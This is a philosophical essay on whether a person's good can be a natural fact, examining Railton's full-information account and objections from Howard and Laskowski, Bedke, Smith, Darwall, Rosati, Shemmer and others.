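Howard and Laskowski believe that critics have dismissed the normativity objection too quickly. They begin with naturalists who apply the simplest form of Kripke's theory to "right". On this view, the word means just the thing it refers to, and only investigation can reveal what that is. Someone who hears the name "Bill" for the first time cannot tell whether Bill is a yellow rose, since people can name roses. If "rightness" worked the same way, we could not know without investigation that rightness is not a yellow rose, but we do know this.

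Naturalists can avoid the problem by associating the word with a description. Howard and Laskowski give the example "the actions that a maximally informed observer would want to perform", which excludes roses because a rose is not an action. Railton's definition could do the same for a person's good. But Howard and Laskowski argue that this creates a new difficulty about fundamental principles. Suppose the basic moral principle is to maximize the balance of pleasure over pain. Anyone who understands this principle can see that the day of the week and the city we are in are no part of why it holds, just as the day of the week is no part of why seven is prime.

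To explain this, Howard and Laskowski borrow a distinction from the philosopher Kit Fine. "Socrates exists or he does not" is true in every possible world because the facts of each world make one half of the sentence true. "Socrates is self-identical" is also true in every world, but its truth doesn't depend on how things are in any of them. Howard and Laskowski call truths of the second kind "unworldly", and they think that fundamental moral principles are unworldly too. The facts that scientists study have a place and a time. If all natural facts are of that sort, no natural fact could make a fundamental moral principle true.

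Whether clear fluids are good for Lonnie depends on facts located in space and time, such as his dehydration. But the general principle is that what people would want for their actual selves, if fully informed, is good for them, and its truth doesn't seem to depend on anyone's physical condition. So if the argument works for morality, there is also a version of it for a person's good.

Bedke raises two main problems. One is that Howard and Laskowski assume that principles come before particular cases, when the cases could come first. Clear fluids would be good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, other things would be good for other people because of facts about them, and the principle would merely sum up the pattern. The principle would then rest indirectly on natural facts.

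The other problem is more serious because it remains even if no natural fact makes the principle true. Something is luminous if and only if it radiates light, and this does not depend on how things happen to be. Yet being luminous may simply *be* radiating light. Likewise, the principle about informed wants could be unworldly even if being good for a person is the same property as being what their informed self would want for them. A fact doesn't explain itself, so someone who accepts this identity should not expect the natural fact to explain the normative one. Howard and Laskowski acknowledge other responses, such as rejecting Fine's distinction or counting more facts as natural than those about what is where and when.

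### Do normative concepts reveal what they are about?

To fill these gaps, Bedke proposes the *Argument from Normative Transparency*. Normative concepts present the properties they pick out as having a nature that only normative terms can describe. Natural properties have no such nature, so normative concepts rule out any identity between normative and natural properties.

A naturalist can accept part of this. When Lonnie thinks that he has a reason to put down the milk, he thinks of that reason as having authority over what he does. But having such authority might turn out to be a natural property, such as being the basis of an ideal adviser's advice, which is one of Bedke's own examples. The concept of a reason excludes this possibility only if it is "transparent", meaning that anyone who has the concept thereby knows what being a reason really is. Van Roojen suspects that Parfit relied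 on something similar, since Parfit thought that people come to grasp the basic normative concepts by thinking thoughts that contain them.

Pain may be transparent in this way. Some philosophers hold that we know what pain is just by feeling it. But the comparison gives limited support, because pain is a state of mind and the goodness of a drink for Lonnie is not a state of his mind when he thinks about it. Bedke is also unsure how anyone could tell that normative concepts are transparent. Elizabeth Anscombe found in the emphatic moral "ought" only a "mesmeric force" left over from an abandoned way of thinking. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons concluded that introspection can't reveal whether moral experience purports to be about properties in the world.

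Bedke sees more promise in an argument from explanation. Something should explain why normative thoughts present their objects as authoritative. If normative concepts were transparent, the explanation would be that these thoughts reveal properties that really have authority. Naturalists often say that we project our attitudes onto the world, but Bedke objects that this is a metaphor until somebody describes the mechanism. That demand is reasonable, though a missing mechanism is weak evidence that no natural explanation exists. Bedke does not endorse the argument and remains unconvinced that normative concepts are transparent.

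### A recent argument from ordinary moral language

Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, starts from what people ordinarily mean by "ought". The paper appeared in the journal *Organon F*. In outline, the argument is:

1. The language of psychology and the natural sciences is enough to state what any natural fact is.
2. Purely descriptive language, which makes claims about what is and not about what ought to be, can express anything that this scientific language can.
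3. So all natural facts are descriptive facts.
4. On the ordinary meaning of "ought", facts about what people morally ought to do are not purely descriptive.
5. So if we keep the ordinary meaning, these facts are not natural.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on its definitions. Tisthammer builds premise 4 into the definition of "folk moral semantics" and stipulates that psychology deals only with descriptive facts. To show that ordinary speakers use "ought" in this way, Tisthammer offers examples and an appeal to Hume, but no survey of speakers. Tisthammer also accepts that a naturalist may adopt a different moral semantics, on which morality is perfectly natural. Railton, who offers a reforming definition of a person's good, could respond similarly.

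Tisthammer also allows that an act might be obligatory exactly when it has some descriptive quality, just as something is water exactly when it is H2O. This quality would not capture the sense of the word "ought". Tisthammer can conclude that obligation is not natural only by assuming that the sense of "ought" reveals what obligation is. This assumption is close to the transparency that Bedke could not establish.

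Even if the argument succeeds for moral obligation, it doesn't apply to a person's good. Tisthammer restricts it to the moral "ought" and leaves open that facts about value may be neither descriptive facts nor moral "oughts." The paper treats "If Jill wants to do well in school, she ought to study" as descriptive, because it states only what Jill needs to do to reach her goal. "If Lonnie wants to recover, he ought to drink clear fluids" would count as descriptive for the same reason. Tisthammer also mentions a prudential quality as a possible example of something purely descriptive.

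Ordinary talk about a person's good also supports the argument less than talk about moral duty does. Railton observes in *Naturalism and Prescriptivity* that people believe and assert statements about someone's good, support them with evidence and use them in explanations. For example, we might say that a man has fewer wild swings of enthusiasm and disappointment now that he has a clearer idea of what is good for him. This doesn't show that such statements are *only* descriptive. But to extend Tisthammer's argument to Lonnie, a critic would have to show that "clear fluids are good for him" ordinarily implies an "ought" that does not depend on his goals. Darwall's proposal that a person's good is what one ought to desire for them for their own sake would supply an "ought". The critic would still have to show that ordinary speakers mean this by "good for", and that no natural fact could constitute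 such an "ought".

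## How naturalists explain the normative force of a person's good

For Railton, what Lonnie ought to do depends on Lonnie's goals. He relies on hypothetical reasons, which depend on what an agent wants or cares about, and does without categorical reasons, which would hold whatever the agent wanted. So to explain normative force, he has to connect a person's good with what that person cares about or could come to care about.

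### The commending force of one's own ends

In *Moral Realism*, Railton adopts an instrumental conception of reason, on which people have reason to do what advances their ends. He thinks this is, despite its faults, the clearest notion we have of what a reason to act is. It also makes sense of how reasons recommend actions. If Lonnie badly wants to settle his stomach and a doctor tells him that clear fluids will do it, anyone can see the "commending force" of this information for him. We would struggle to understand someone who sincerely claimed to have an end but denied that it gave them any reason to act, even one that other considerations might outweigh.

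In *Reply to John Skorupski*, Railton (2008) rejects the suggestion that what makes it true that someone has a reason to do something is that doing it would advance their aims. This fits the order of explanation in his account of a person's good. A doctor who wanted to give Lonnie a reason to drink would mention his dehydration. Lonnie's wish to feel better helps explain why the dehydration matters to him, but the doctor wouldn't need to mention that wish.

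In *Mind and Value*, Heal suggests why it is hard to dismiss the thought that we ought to take the means to our ends. Some "oughts" are easy to dismiss. A man may agree that mourners ought to dress sombrely, but find the custom silly and wear a bright coat to the funeral. Heal contrasts this with an "ought" that depends on what matters to a creature, meaning whatever is needed for things to go well from its point of view. If one available action is the best way to promote what matters to the creature, it ought to take that action. A person can't intelligibly accept an "ought" of this kind and add "so what?", because recognizing that something matters to you rules out being detached from it. The person may still not act, because other things may matter more or because depression may leave them feeling no urgency.

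This explains well why hypothetical reasons have force, but only for people who recognize that something they care about is at stake. Lonnie can easily recognize this when the reason concerns his stomach, but he may not if he is told only that Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink.

Railton doesn't claim the same hold for morality. He borrows from Hume a knave who cheats whenever it suits him. Railton's Knave knows what justice is, uses the notion in his calculations and admits that his own attitude is unjust. He then asks, "But what is that to me?" Knave has not misunderstood anything and may be reasoning faultlessly, but he lacks the ends that justice serves. Railton accepts this result and thinks that morality can still guide action, because it advances significant and enduring ends that many people have. It would be stranger if Knave could be just as indifferent to his own good.

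### What has to engage the person

The instrumental conception can explain why Lonnie should drink clear fluids as a means to health, but not why health is good for him in itself. It explains even less in the case of Zhuang's David, who does not yet care about music and may have no other end that the festival would serve.

In "Facts and Values", also from 1986, Railton considers the thesis that every normative judgment must find an inner response in the person it applies to. He does not accept this for all kinds of normative assessment, for the reason Knave illustrates, but he accepts a version of it for intrinsic value. He holds that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what they would find at least a little compelling or attractive if they were rational and aware. His phrase "intolerably alienated" expresses this requirement, which philosophers now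 often call the resonance constraint.

The qualification "if they were rational and aware" lets Railton say that music is good for David although it doesn't appeal to him today, but it also means that the requirement guarantees engagement only for an informed David. John Skorupski doubted even this, because A+, the informed counterpart of a person A, might have no desires at all about what the actual A wants. Railton replies that A+ has to say what he would want to want if he were "stuck with living the rest of A's life". Nobody would be indifferent to that. The reply also helps with the actual person, who is in the position that A+ imagines. If David cares how the rest of his life goes, he can learn something about a matter he already cares about from what his informed counterpart wants. That gives him a hypothetical reason to take those wants seriously, though not yet a desire to hear any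 music.

Zhuang argues that no explanation of what the informed David wants will serve Railton's purposes. If outsiders can't tell what the informed David would want, Zhuang argues, David's good seems to rest on his own opinion of it, which makes the account circular. But David's good could be hard for others to discover without depending on his opinion of it. If outsiders infer the informed David's wants from David's present desires, Zhuang objects that value then depends on David's state of mind. But Railton requires only that facts about value be independent of what anyone *believes* about them, and a person can have a desire without believing that they have it. The remaining possibility is that the informed David's wants include desires David would acquire only through the idealization. Even if David's disposition to acquire them is a present fact about him, Railton has to explain how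 that disposition could have any force for David as he is.

### A desire under suspicion

Railton's explanation begins with someone who wants something but wonders whether it is really part of their good. Suppose Nadia wonders this about her wish to open a restaurant. According to Railton, such doubts typically arise because people feel that they know too little about the thing they want, themselves or the world. They may also suspect that they are not thinking well about what they do know. Perhaps Nadia was captivated by one lovely evening in a friend's dining room, or the dullest parts of her job have made every alternative look good.

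Suppose she learns that, if she were fully informed and rational, she would still want herself to want the restaurant. This would presumably weaken her doubt. If she learns that her informed self would want her *not* to want it, her doubt would presumably grow. Her desire might survive even then, since people often go on wanting things they have good grounds to distrust. But Railton expects that if she became "genuinely and vividly convinced" that full reflection did not support the desire, she would feel that this counted against acting on it.

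He concedes that reason or logic may not require Nadia to adjust her desire to her new belief, and that the adjustment may be "merely psychological". He adds that naturalistic theories of value treat such psychological phenomena as basic.

So Railton has described a tendency, and whether people generally have it is an empirical matter. He hasn't shown that Nadia would be making a mistake if her desire stayed as it was.

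The example does give Nadia somewhat more than a tendency, because she already worries that she is acting from ignorance or infatuation, and the news about her informed self answers that worry. If she wants to avoid staking her savings on a desire that comes from either, the news also gives her a hypothetical reason to hesitate. It gives no such reason to someone who never shared the worry and remains unmoved.

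In the review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Thornton complains that Railton is strangely silent about how correctness and incorrectness fit into a world of natural facts. The complaint applies to Nadia's case. Suppose her desire fades after she studies the accounts of fifty small restaurants. This change need not be a correction, just as toothpaste changes the taste of orange juice without correcting an error. Railton could reply that Nadia supplies the standard. She was afraid that a few attractive features had misled her, and she has now looked at the others. Her change of mind is therefore a correction in a fairly ordinary sense, though only relative to a concern she happens to have. Thornton seems to want an account of correctness that does not depend on anyone's concerns.

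### Force without compulsion

In *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*, Railton explains why he does not look for a stronger kind of force. Prescriptions could have force that depended on no interest of the agent only if a substantive theory of rationality were correct, meaning one on which reason requires certain things of people whatever their motives. The problem the paper addresses arises from a sense that no such theory can be made to work.

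Railton therefore asks what a naturalist can achieve with the view, usually credited to Hume, that reason serves ends. His example is a hedonist who takes happiness to be a class of experiences. He thinks his own account in "Facts and Values" is more plausible, but hedonism makes the strategy easy to see. Happiness is a psychological state, so it can appear in empirical explanations, and almost everyone wants to be happy. So almost anyone who learns that changing jobs would make them happier will count that in favor of the change, without needing the "rational command" that some philosophers think a person's good must involve.

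The drawback is that this normative force is contingent. If a creature didn't care at all about its own happiness, the hedonist could give it no reason to care. Railton faces the same difficulty with a person who doesn't care what A+ would want for them.

Railton's *Normative force and normative freedom* (1999) makes this looseness look less like a defect. We think normative claims have a compelling authority, but also that nobody properly respects a claim if they comply automatically or under coercion, or if a definition trivially guarantees their compliance. Railton argues that Hume and Kant both found a convincing combination of force and freedom in aesthetic experience. A person who listens to a string quartet many times may gradually come to hear what is good in it. The music draws them in, although nobody ordered them to like it and no definition ensured that they would. In Railton's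 terms, their judgment has become attuned to the features that constitute value. Thornton reports that Railton also uses Kant's work on aesthetic judgment to suggest that norms do not go "all the way down", which would mean that people must at some point respond to things without applying a further rule.

This makes the "merely psychological" concession look less damaging. If the meaning of "good for Nadia" guaranteed that she would drop her plan on hearing from her informed self, her compliance would be too automatic to count as respect for a reason. Railton therefore has cause to want part of the gap that critics find between accepting what A+ wants and being moved by it.

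But people can also grow used to things that are bad for them. A smoker may come to love cigarettes as slowly as a listener comes to love a quartet, and feel just as strongly drawn to them. Railton can say that the listener is attuned to value and the smoker merely conditioned, because a fully informed self is less likely to support the smoker's liking. This reply relies on the idealization again, so the comparison with music illustrates the kind of authority he has in mind without showing that the wants of A+ have it.

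### Smith's argument from coherence

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith claims more than a tendency. Like Railton, he connects value with what people would want under ideal conditions. In his view, to believe that an action is desirable is to believe that one would want oneself to do it, in one's actual circumstances, if one were fully rational. Applied to Nadia, his argument for the practical force of this belief runs roughly as follows:

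1. Nadia believes that, if she were fully rational, she would want her actual self to give up the restaurant.
2. If she has this belief but no desire to give it up, her attitudes are less coherent than they would be if she had both.
3. Rationality requires coherence among a person's attitudes.
4. So if Nadia has the belief and lacks the desire, she is to that extent irrational.

Weakness of will or depression may keep Nadia's desires from changing, so Smith doesn't conclude that they will change. If they don't, he would say that Nadia had failed by the standards of reason, whereas Railton's example shows only that a usual psychological effect did not occur.

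Smith's argument depends mostly on the second premise, which looks plausible partly because the same is true of beliefs. If a driver thinks that anyone with all the evidence would believe that a bridge is unsafe, but does not believe it himself, his attitudes clearly clash. His belief is supposed to match a fact about the bridge, and better evidence is a better guide to that fact. It is less clear what fact Nadia's desire is supposed to match. If it is supposed to match what is good for Nadia, Smith's argument takes for granted the notion that a naturalist hoped to explain.

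Smith's defenders could answer that Nadia and her ideal self both have desires about Nadia's actual life, and that Nadia regards her ideal self as better placed to form them. It would be odd to reject the judgment of someone you trust more than yourself on a question. This answer works for people who see the idealization as an improvement. The orderly woman in Rosati's example is not sure that she does, at least if full rationality would leave her love of order untouched. She could believe that her ideal self would want her to stay as she is, yet have no desire to do so, without being obviously incoherent.

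The argument also has a limit. Coherence concerns how Nadia's attitudes fit together, and she could restore it by giving up the belief instead of acquiring the desire. If her evidence for the belief is strong, she can't rationally give it up, so she has to adjust what she wants. But the evidence may be misleading, and her fully rational self might favour the restaurant. Smith's argument would still imply that she is irrational for not wanting to give the restaurant up, although by his own account giving it up might not be desirable. So he shows that rationality imposes a requirement on people with certain *beliefs* about their ideal selves. He would need a further argument to show that what the ideal self actually wants gives a person a reason.

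Railton can't simply adopt Smith's argument, because on the instrumental conception a person who ignores A+ has not necessarily failed to take the means to any end. He would have to add a requirement of coherence to his notion of rationality. This is less ambitious than the substantive theories he set aside in 1989, since coherence alone doesn't require Nadia to pursue any particular end. Smith goes further and thinks that fully rational people would revise their desires into a more unified set, and that they would all end up wanting the same things for the same circumstances. Railton, however, expects people's interests to differ with their constitutions. A naturalist who took only the coherence requirement from Smith would still have to explain why coherence has authority over what a person wants.

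### Does the engagement requirement support the account?

Railton's explanation of why intrinsic goods have force depends on the requirement that a person's good engage them. In *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?*, Königs (2022) argues that nobody has stated this requirement well enough for it to support subjectivism, the family of theories on which things are good for people because of their attitudes. Subjectivists say that a person's good must "fit" or "resonate with" the person, or must not be "alien" to them. This is supposedly the beating heart of their view. Under Königs's No-Beating-Heart Challenge, a satisfactory statement of the idea must say something different from subjectivism itself (*Distinctness*), must not support rival theories equally well (*Exclusiveness*), and must spell the idea out instead of relying on metaphor (*Explicitness*). Königs argues that no statement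 meets these criteria.

Railton's version has the same difficulty. "Alienated" is a metaphor, and "some connection" with what a person finds attractive could mean many things. We could make it precise by saying that something is intrinsically good for A only if A, with full information, would want it for their actual self. But this is already half of Railton's theory, so anyone who doubts the theory will doubt this too. On a weaker version, something is intrinsically good for a person only if they could come to care about it. Many objectivists, who think that friendship and knowledge are good for people whatever their attitudes, could accept that, because nearly everyone can come to care about friendship.

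The challenge does more damage to Railton's case against objective accounts than to his explanation of normative force. To show that his account is better than an objective one, he needs a statement of the requirement that his opponents have independent grounds to accept and cannot use themselves. He needs less to explain normative force. Even a requirement that repeats part of his theory may be true, and if it is, every intrinsic good would appeal to a fully informed person. But an objectivist whose list of goods contains only things that people can come to love could give a similar explanation, so Railton gains no advantage over that kind of objectivist.

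Railton may also not have captured what makes the idea attractive. We pity a person who spends their life on things they don't care about. Suppose parents push their son into medicine because he would want it for himself if he knew everything about medicine and about himself. They may be right, yet he may still feel as alienated from his work as if they had chosen it at random. Railton can reply that A+ would know about this misery and take it into account. That would make A+ less likely to choose such a life for A, but it wouldn't restore the link with A's actual attitudes, whose absence made alienation seem so bad.

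### Wanting things and caring about someone

In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Stephen Darwall makes a different criticism of accounts like Railton's. He argues that what a person would rationally want, even with full information, may be good from that person's point of view without being good *for* them. People care about rainforests, justice and their children's lives after their own deaths. A fully informed mother might want her actual self to refuse an expensive treatment so that her daughter could go to university, but it doesn't follow that refusing would benefit the mother.

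An act has commending force for someone when it advances any of their ends, selfish or not. Heal speaks of things going well from a creature's point of view rather than *for* the creature, because a reflective person may greatly value states of affairs that don't involve them at all. So Railton's best explanation of why an end has normative force for people does not apply specifically to their own good.

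Railton notices the difficulty in a note to *Moral Realism*, where he says that a full theory of value would probably show the concept of someone's good to be slightly different from the concept of what is desirable for them, but that this doesn't affect his argument there. In his reply to Skorupski, he distinguishes the value of a life for the person who leads it, which is closest to well-being, from the values realized through that life, which give it significance and worth in the person's own eyes. The mother's refusal would belong to the second category. But the distinction doesn't determine which of A+'s wants belong to the first, and Railton's definition of a person's good needs a way to sort them.

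Darwall proposes that a person's good is what one ought to want for them for their own sake. This excludes the mother's refusal of treatment from her good, since someone who wanted only what was best for her would want her to have the treatment. On Darwall's account, everyone who cares about a person has reason to heed that person's good, but the person has this reason only if they care about themselves. Someone who despises themselves might want to suffer, even when fully informed and imagining the rest of their life from the inside. Railton observes that A+, the fully informed version of A, would not be indifferent to A's life, but this does not rule out such hostility.

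A naturalist could borrow part of Darwall's proposal and count only what A+ would want for A out of concern for A. Concern for someone is a psychological state, so this needs no prior notion of A's good. A's good would then have commending force for anyone who shares that concern, and most people have such concern for themselves. But Darwall's proposal also contains an "ought", and he could still ask whether someone who cares about A *ought* to want what A+ would want for A out of concern.

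## "So what?": why the actual person should care what the counterpart wants

Someone can accept everything Railton says about A+, their fully informed counterpart, agree that A+ would want them to seek a certain thing, find no error in how A+ reached that view, and still ask why they should care what A+ wants.

### Knave's question

Railton's Knave admits that he is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" He thinks justice is real, unlike many religious ideas, which he regards as fictions that prey on weak minds. He knows that most people must be just to have much of what makes life worthwhile. He rejects only the claim that anyone who sees what is just automatically has a reason to do it, which he considers a myth. Similarly, he believes that wealth exists but disbelieves moralists who say that the rich are never truly happy.

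Hume held that if there were moral facts, they would give every rational being a reason to act, whatever its desires. Railton uses Knave to reject this. Knave can judge how well an action meets a standard he recognizes as genuine and still not value what the standard measures.

Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, might say the same about his own good. He could agree that Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids and still ask why that should matter to him. The philosopher Mark Johnston thought in 1989 that such a reply makes sense. In a passage quoted in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle 1999), Johnston imagines learning that an ideal observer's evaluation differs from his own. He writes that he may answer "So what?" "without showing any contempt for reason or value". In his view, he can coherently see no reason to get into the ideal condition, or to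 bring his evaluations into line with those he would have there.

As an argument against Railton, the shrug might run as follows:

1. A person who is thinking clearly can't be wholly indifferent to what they see is good for them.
2. A person who is thinking clearly can be wholly indifferent to what A+ would want for them.
3. So being good for a person is not the same as being what A+ would want for them.

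The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. An airline passenger may feel nothing when he hears that the person in seat 14C has won a car, because he has forgotten that 14C is his own seat. He would care if he heard that *he* had won, though both reports describe the same win. Similarly, Lonnie may be indifferent only because he has not connected what Lonnie-Plus wants with his own wish to feel better. The critic can reply that the passenger will care once he checks his boarding pass, whereas A may remain indifferent even after making every such connection. To support this, the critic has to explain what difference could remain between A and A+.

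Some philosophers would also reject the first premise. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, argues against the weaker idea that something can intrinsically benefit a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. Sarch rejects all five of Connie Rosati's arguments for this idea and adds that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with the version she prefers. If so, a person's indifference is no special problem for Railton. But Railton can't easily use this defence, because he requires that a person's good be able to engage them.

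### An adviser who feels what A cannot

In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (*Ethics*, 1995), Rosati explains how the actual person could understand everything and still not care what her counterpart wants. Norlin (1995) illustrates her argument with a person who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Her counterpart must fully understand how uncomfortable this makes them, which requires empathizing with them. The counterpart may then want her to keep quiet. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care about this wish. Norlin adds that someone who hates chocolate need not order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

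Lonnie-Plus learns some facts about dehydration and applies them to an end that Lonnie already has. The tactless woman's counterpart, by contrast, can take in the facts only by acquiring a new capacity to feel, which brings new ends with it. Rosati thinks that the news of what you would want if fully informed must have some "pull for you", even if the thing itself still doesn't move you. The woman may feel no pull, because she may say that the informed person is not really her.

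Railton has a good reply to anyone who doesn't care what A+ wants because A+ has different tastes. A+ gives advice about A's life and circumstances. A counterpart who loves chocolate also knows that the actual woman hates it, and so has no reason to want her to order the pie. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose counterpart has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to tackle a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good, but Railton avoids this difficulty by asking what the counterpart would want in the labourer's place.

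The tactless woman's case is harder to answer, because empathy can affect what her counterpart wants *for her*. If her remarks are driving away friends she would miss, tact serves an end she already has, and the counterpart's empathy only makes this easier to see. If the counterpart instead wants her friends spared for their own sake, the woman can ask Knave's question with some justification, since sparing them is good for them but not obviously for her. A third possibility causes Railton the most trouble. With more empathy, she might have closer friendships than any she can now imagine wanting. These would be good for her, but nothing she cares about now obviously gives her a reason to seek the change.

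Rosati's conclusion is milder than the example suggests. According to Shemmer, she does not require A+ to be the same person as A in the ordinary sense, and she thinks people can grant authority to the informed standpoint as long as it addresses the concerns that made them look for a wider view. The empathetic counterpart can do this for the woman only if she has been wondering about something like why her friends no longer call.

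Norlin says that it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their adviser wanted for them, and doesn't discuss it further. But a survey of how many people wouldn't care could not establish whether those people were overlooking a reason to care.

### Changes that A might not welcome

Rosati also argues that full information would change A's personality so much that it might introduce repugnant traits. For example, someone who vividly grasped all the suffering in the world might become callous in self-defence, and A would then have little reason to heed them.

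Beaulieu answers that the changes the full information account calls for are beneficial. If "beneficial" means "good for A", this reply relies on the notion that Railton set out to explain. If "beneficial" means only that A+ knows more and reasons better, the reply doesn't rule out callousness.

Beaulieu also claims that personal ideals belong to the motivational system that is idealized. This suggests a better reading, on which a change is beneficial when it brings A closer to A's own ideals. A tactless woman who admires considerate people could then see her empathetic counterpart as an improvement on herself, and would have some reason to listen to her. The reply works for people who are dissatisfied with their own character, but not for a woman who regards consideration for others as weakness.

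Rosati also argues that A+ could not exist. A+ has to compare very different lives. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress, whereas eating licorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't give a person new tastes. Most people would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. In Norlin's summary, an adviser who could appreciate both would be so much of a chameleon that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. David Sobel made a similar argument in 1994. Norlin thinks Rosati has found vexing problems but hasn't shown that such an adviser is impossible. Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against the view as Railton states it.

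Railton had considered a related worry in a note, whether the desires of A+ are definite enough for his purposes. We have a fairly good idea how someone's desires would change if they learned one more thing. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so perhaps we can extrapolate all the way to A+. But this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is a big "if". Rosati's example gives some reason to think that the order does matter. Someone who has spent years learning to notice other people's feelings will not take in the obtuse life the way someone who started with it would.

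Norlin would avoid this problem by defining full information as everything that A is *capable* of knowing. Rosati might accept this definition, since she herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The tactless woman would find this adviser easier to heed, because it would have no feelings that she couldn't have herself. But if she really can't appreciate closer friendships, the adviser would never recommend them, even though we might have thought that she was missing something.

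### A counterpart who is no longer me

Noggle describes how defenders of informed desires end up with such a remote adviser. They start with easy corrections. A man wants a wrench only because he wrongly thinks it will do the job. Cathy would love a cat but wrongly believes she is allergic to them. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat. But other people would need experience or training before they could enjoy opera, and a shy person might love being a comedian if he were less shy. Each further correction looks reasonable, but by the end the adviser has to consider every option from the point of view of every kind of person the actual one could become, which in Noggle's own case would include a monk and a neo-Nazi.

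Railton's idealization adds only information, imagination and instrumental reasoning, but Rosati claims that nobody can have complete and vivid information without further idealization. When the person is idealized that far, critics ask how a person's well-being could consist in satisfying the desires of "some almost godlike ideal being", as Noggle puts it. Noggle includes Don Loeb among these critics, citing his 1995 paper "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good".

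Noggle answers by limiting how far A+ may differ from A. The idealization must preserve the person's "integrity", which means the central concerns, values and commitments that make them who they are. This notion is psychological, so it doesn't depend on whether the same human being survives the change. Noggle could conceivably turn into a neo-Nazi, but he would now be disgusted by that future self and unable to identify with its concerns. But Dave could learn about cats without giving up anything central to him. If A+ keeps A's deepest concerns, A has an obvious reason to care what A+ wants.

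This does much to remove the feeling that A+ is a stranger. It helps Rosati's orderly woman less if her love of order is among the concerns the idealization must preserve. Noggle grants that people might change their deepest concerns on learning what an ideal version of themselves would want. But that would be more a decision about what person to be than about what makes life go well for the person they are. The woman could fairly complain that she was asking both questions at once. The proposal would help her more if her deepest concerns included her admiration for her spontaneous friend Madelyn, because A+ would then have to preserve that admiration too.

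### What A could reasonably come to want

Shemmer's objection begins with the question of how A+ should decide what to want for A, and it does not assume that a person's good must engage them. Suppose John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. This would serve John's goals, but we can't learn from his desire what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if A+ wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, we would suspect him of wanting A to suffer. So the desires of A+ must meet some further standard. We can't require A+ to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the account has to explain. Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable and respect A's autonomy. A+ must have a justification for the advice that could in principle make sense to A, or to someone A reasonably trusts.

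This is very restrictive. Suppose I am about to drink what I think is a glass of gin, but it is actually bitter lemonade, which I dislike. A+ would want me not to want it. But if my desire suddenly vanished for no reason that I could see, I would suffer a kind of psychological break, and A+ could not reasonably wish that on me. Imagining that I know everything A+ knows doesn't help, because I would then be A+, and what is good for him would no longer differ from what is good for me. Shemmer concludes that A+ may want A to have only those desires that A could rationally adopt on learning that A+ wants A to have them.

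If the glass contains petrol, the condition is easy to meet. Someone could show me evidence of what is in the glass, and I already want to stay alive. Shemmer's other cases are harder:

- A man sees the latest Bond film and hates it, although it is a perfectly good action film. Watching it makes him wish he were at something subtler. He would have loved a drama, but he wanted a good action film, and nothing he could have learned about this one gave him a reason to change his mind.
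- A bigot's counterpart spends two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man and loses his prejudice. He now thinks that hatred is spoiling the bigot's life. If the bigot heard about this, he would conclude that his counterpart had lost his mind.

Most of us think each man would be better off taking his counterpart's advice. But on Shemmer's version of the account, the counterpart, A+, can't reasonably want him to take it. So we must either give up the account or revise our intuitions about well-being.

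The man at the cinema may have had more evidence than Shemmer allows. Perhaps he had walked out of his last three action films, or friends who share his taste had disliked this one. A+ could appeal to this evidence and to the man's wish to enjoy his evening. Shemmer would say this appeal relies on the notion of pleasure, which a desire theory is supposed to explain. But a naturalist could treat enjoyment as a psychological state and describe it without first saying what is good for anyone.

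The bigot might be happier without his hatred even though he can't be persuaded to give it up. On Railton's account, facts about the bigot and his circumstances make it true that losing the hatred would be good for him, whether or not anyone could convince him of them. Shemmer objects that an account that explains a person's good by describing a psychological process can't appeal to what is good for them when the process gives the wrong result. That would be a fair complaint if Railton did this, but he can say that A+ responds to facts about how the bigot's life is going, and these don't presuppose a verdict about his good. Railton also allows A+ to want A to *act* as if he had a desire, so A doesn't have to form the desire from nothing. The bigot will still be unmoved, but Shemmer's condition identifies the people whom the advice of A+ could move by reasonable means, and this may be a smaller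 group than the people who have reason to take it.

### David and the music festival

Zhuang also raises the "So what?" objection, in a trilemma about how anyone could tell that the informed David would want the actual David to go to a music festival. If only the informed David could tell, Zhuang finds the account circular. If we could tell from David's present desires, the account is no longer realist. If we could tell only from what David would be like if idealized, the account gives the actual David no reason to go, since he may feel nothing for music now.

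The first two charges fail, because David's good can be hard to discover without being a matter of his opinion, and can depend on his desires without depending on anyone's beliefs about it. A person's interests are also often not so hard to discover. Railton expects people with similar constitutions and circumstances to have similar interests, which is why friends can choose music for each other. Zhuang replies that such similarities only allow a successful guess, and that the same is true even of Lonnie and his fluids. This is correct, but a definition of a person's good doesn't have to tell us how to discover it, just as a definition of diabetes doesn't have to tell a doctor how to test for it.

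Zhuang's stronger example is people who had never listened to music and fell in love with it on first hearing. Their earlier desires would not have shown that music was good for them. Railton can include them by counting their capacity for new tastes, but he then still has to answer David's "So what?"

How strong a reason David has to go to a concert depends on how much he would have to change. Suppose he would enjoy the first one he heard. Then he has a reason to go despite his lack of feeling for music, because he is miserable and presumably wants not to be, just as Lonnie has a reason to drink clear fluids despite his distaste for them. This doesn't treat music as a mere means to happiness, as Zhuang might object, because David's reason for going the first time need not be what makes music good for him. He may go to cheer himself up and find that he likes the music for its own sake.

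Now suppose that David would come to love music only after years of boring training. His counterpart might still want him to start, and David could reasonably ask, "So what?" Railton can reply that David already has the capacity to love music, but he also has the capacities to love chess, prayer and cigarettes. David needs to know why his counterpart's choice among them should guide him.

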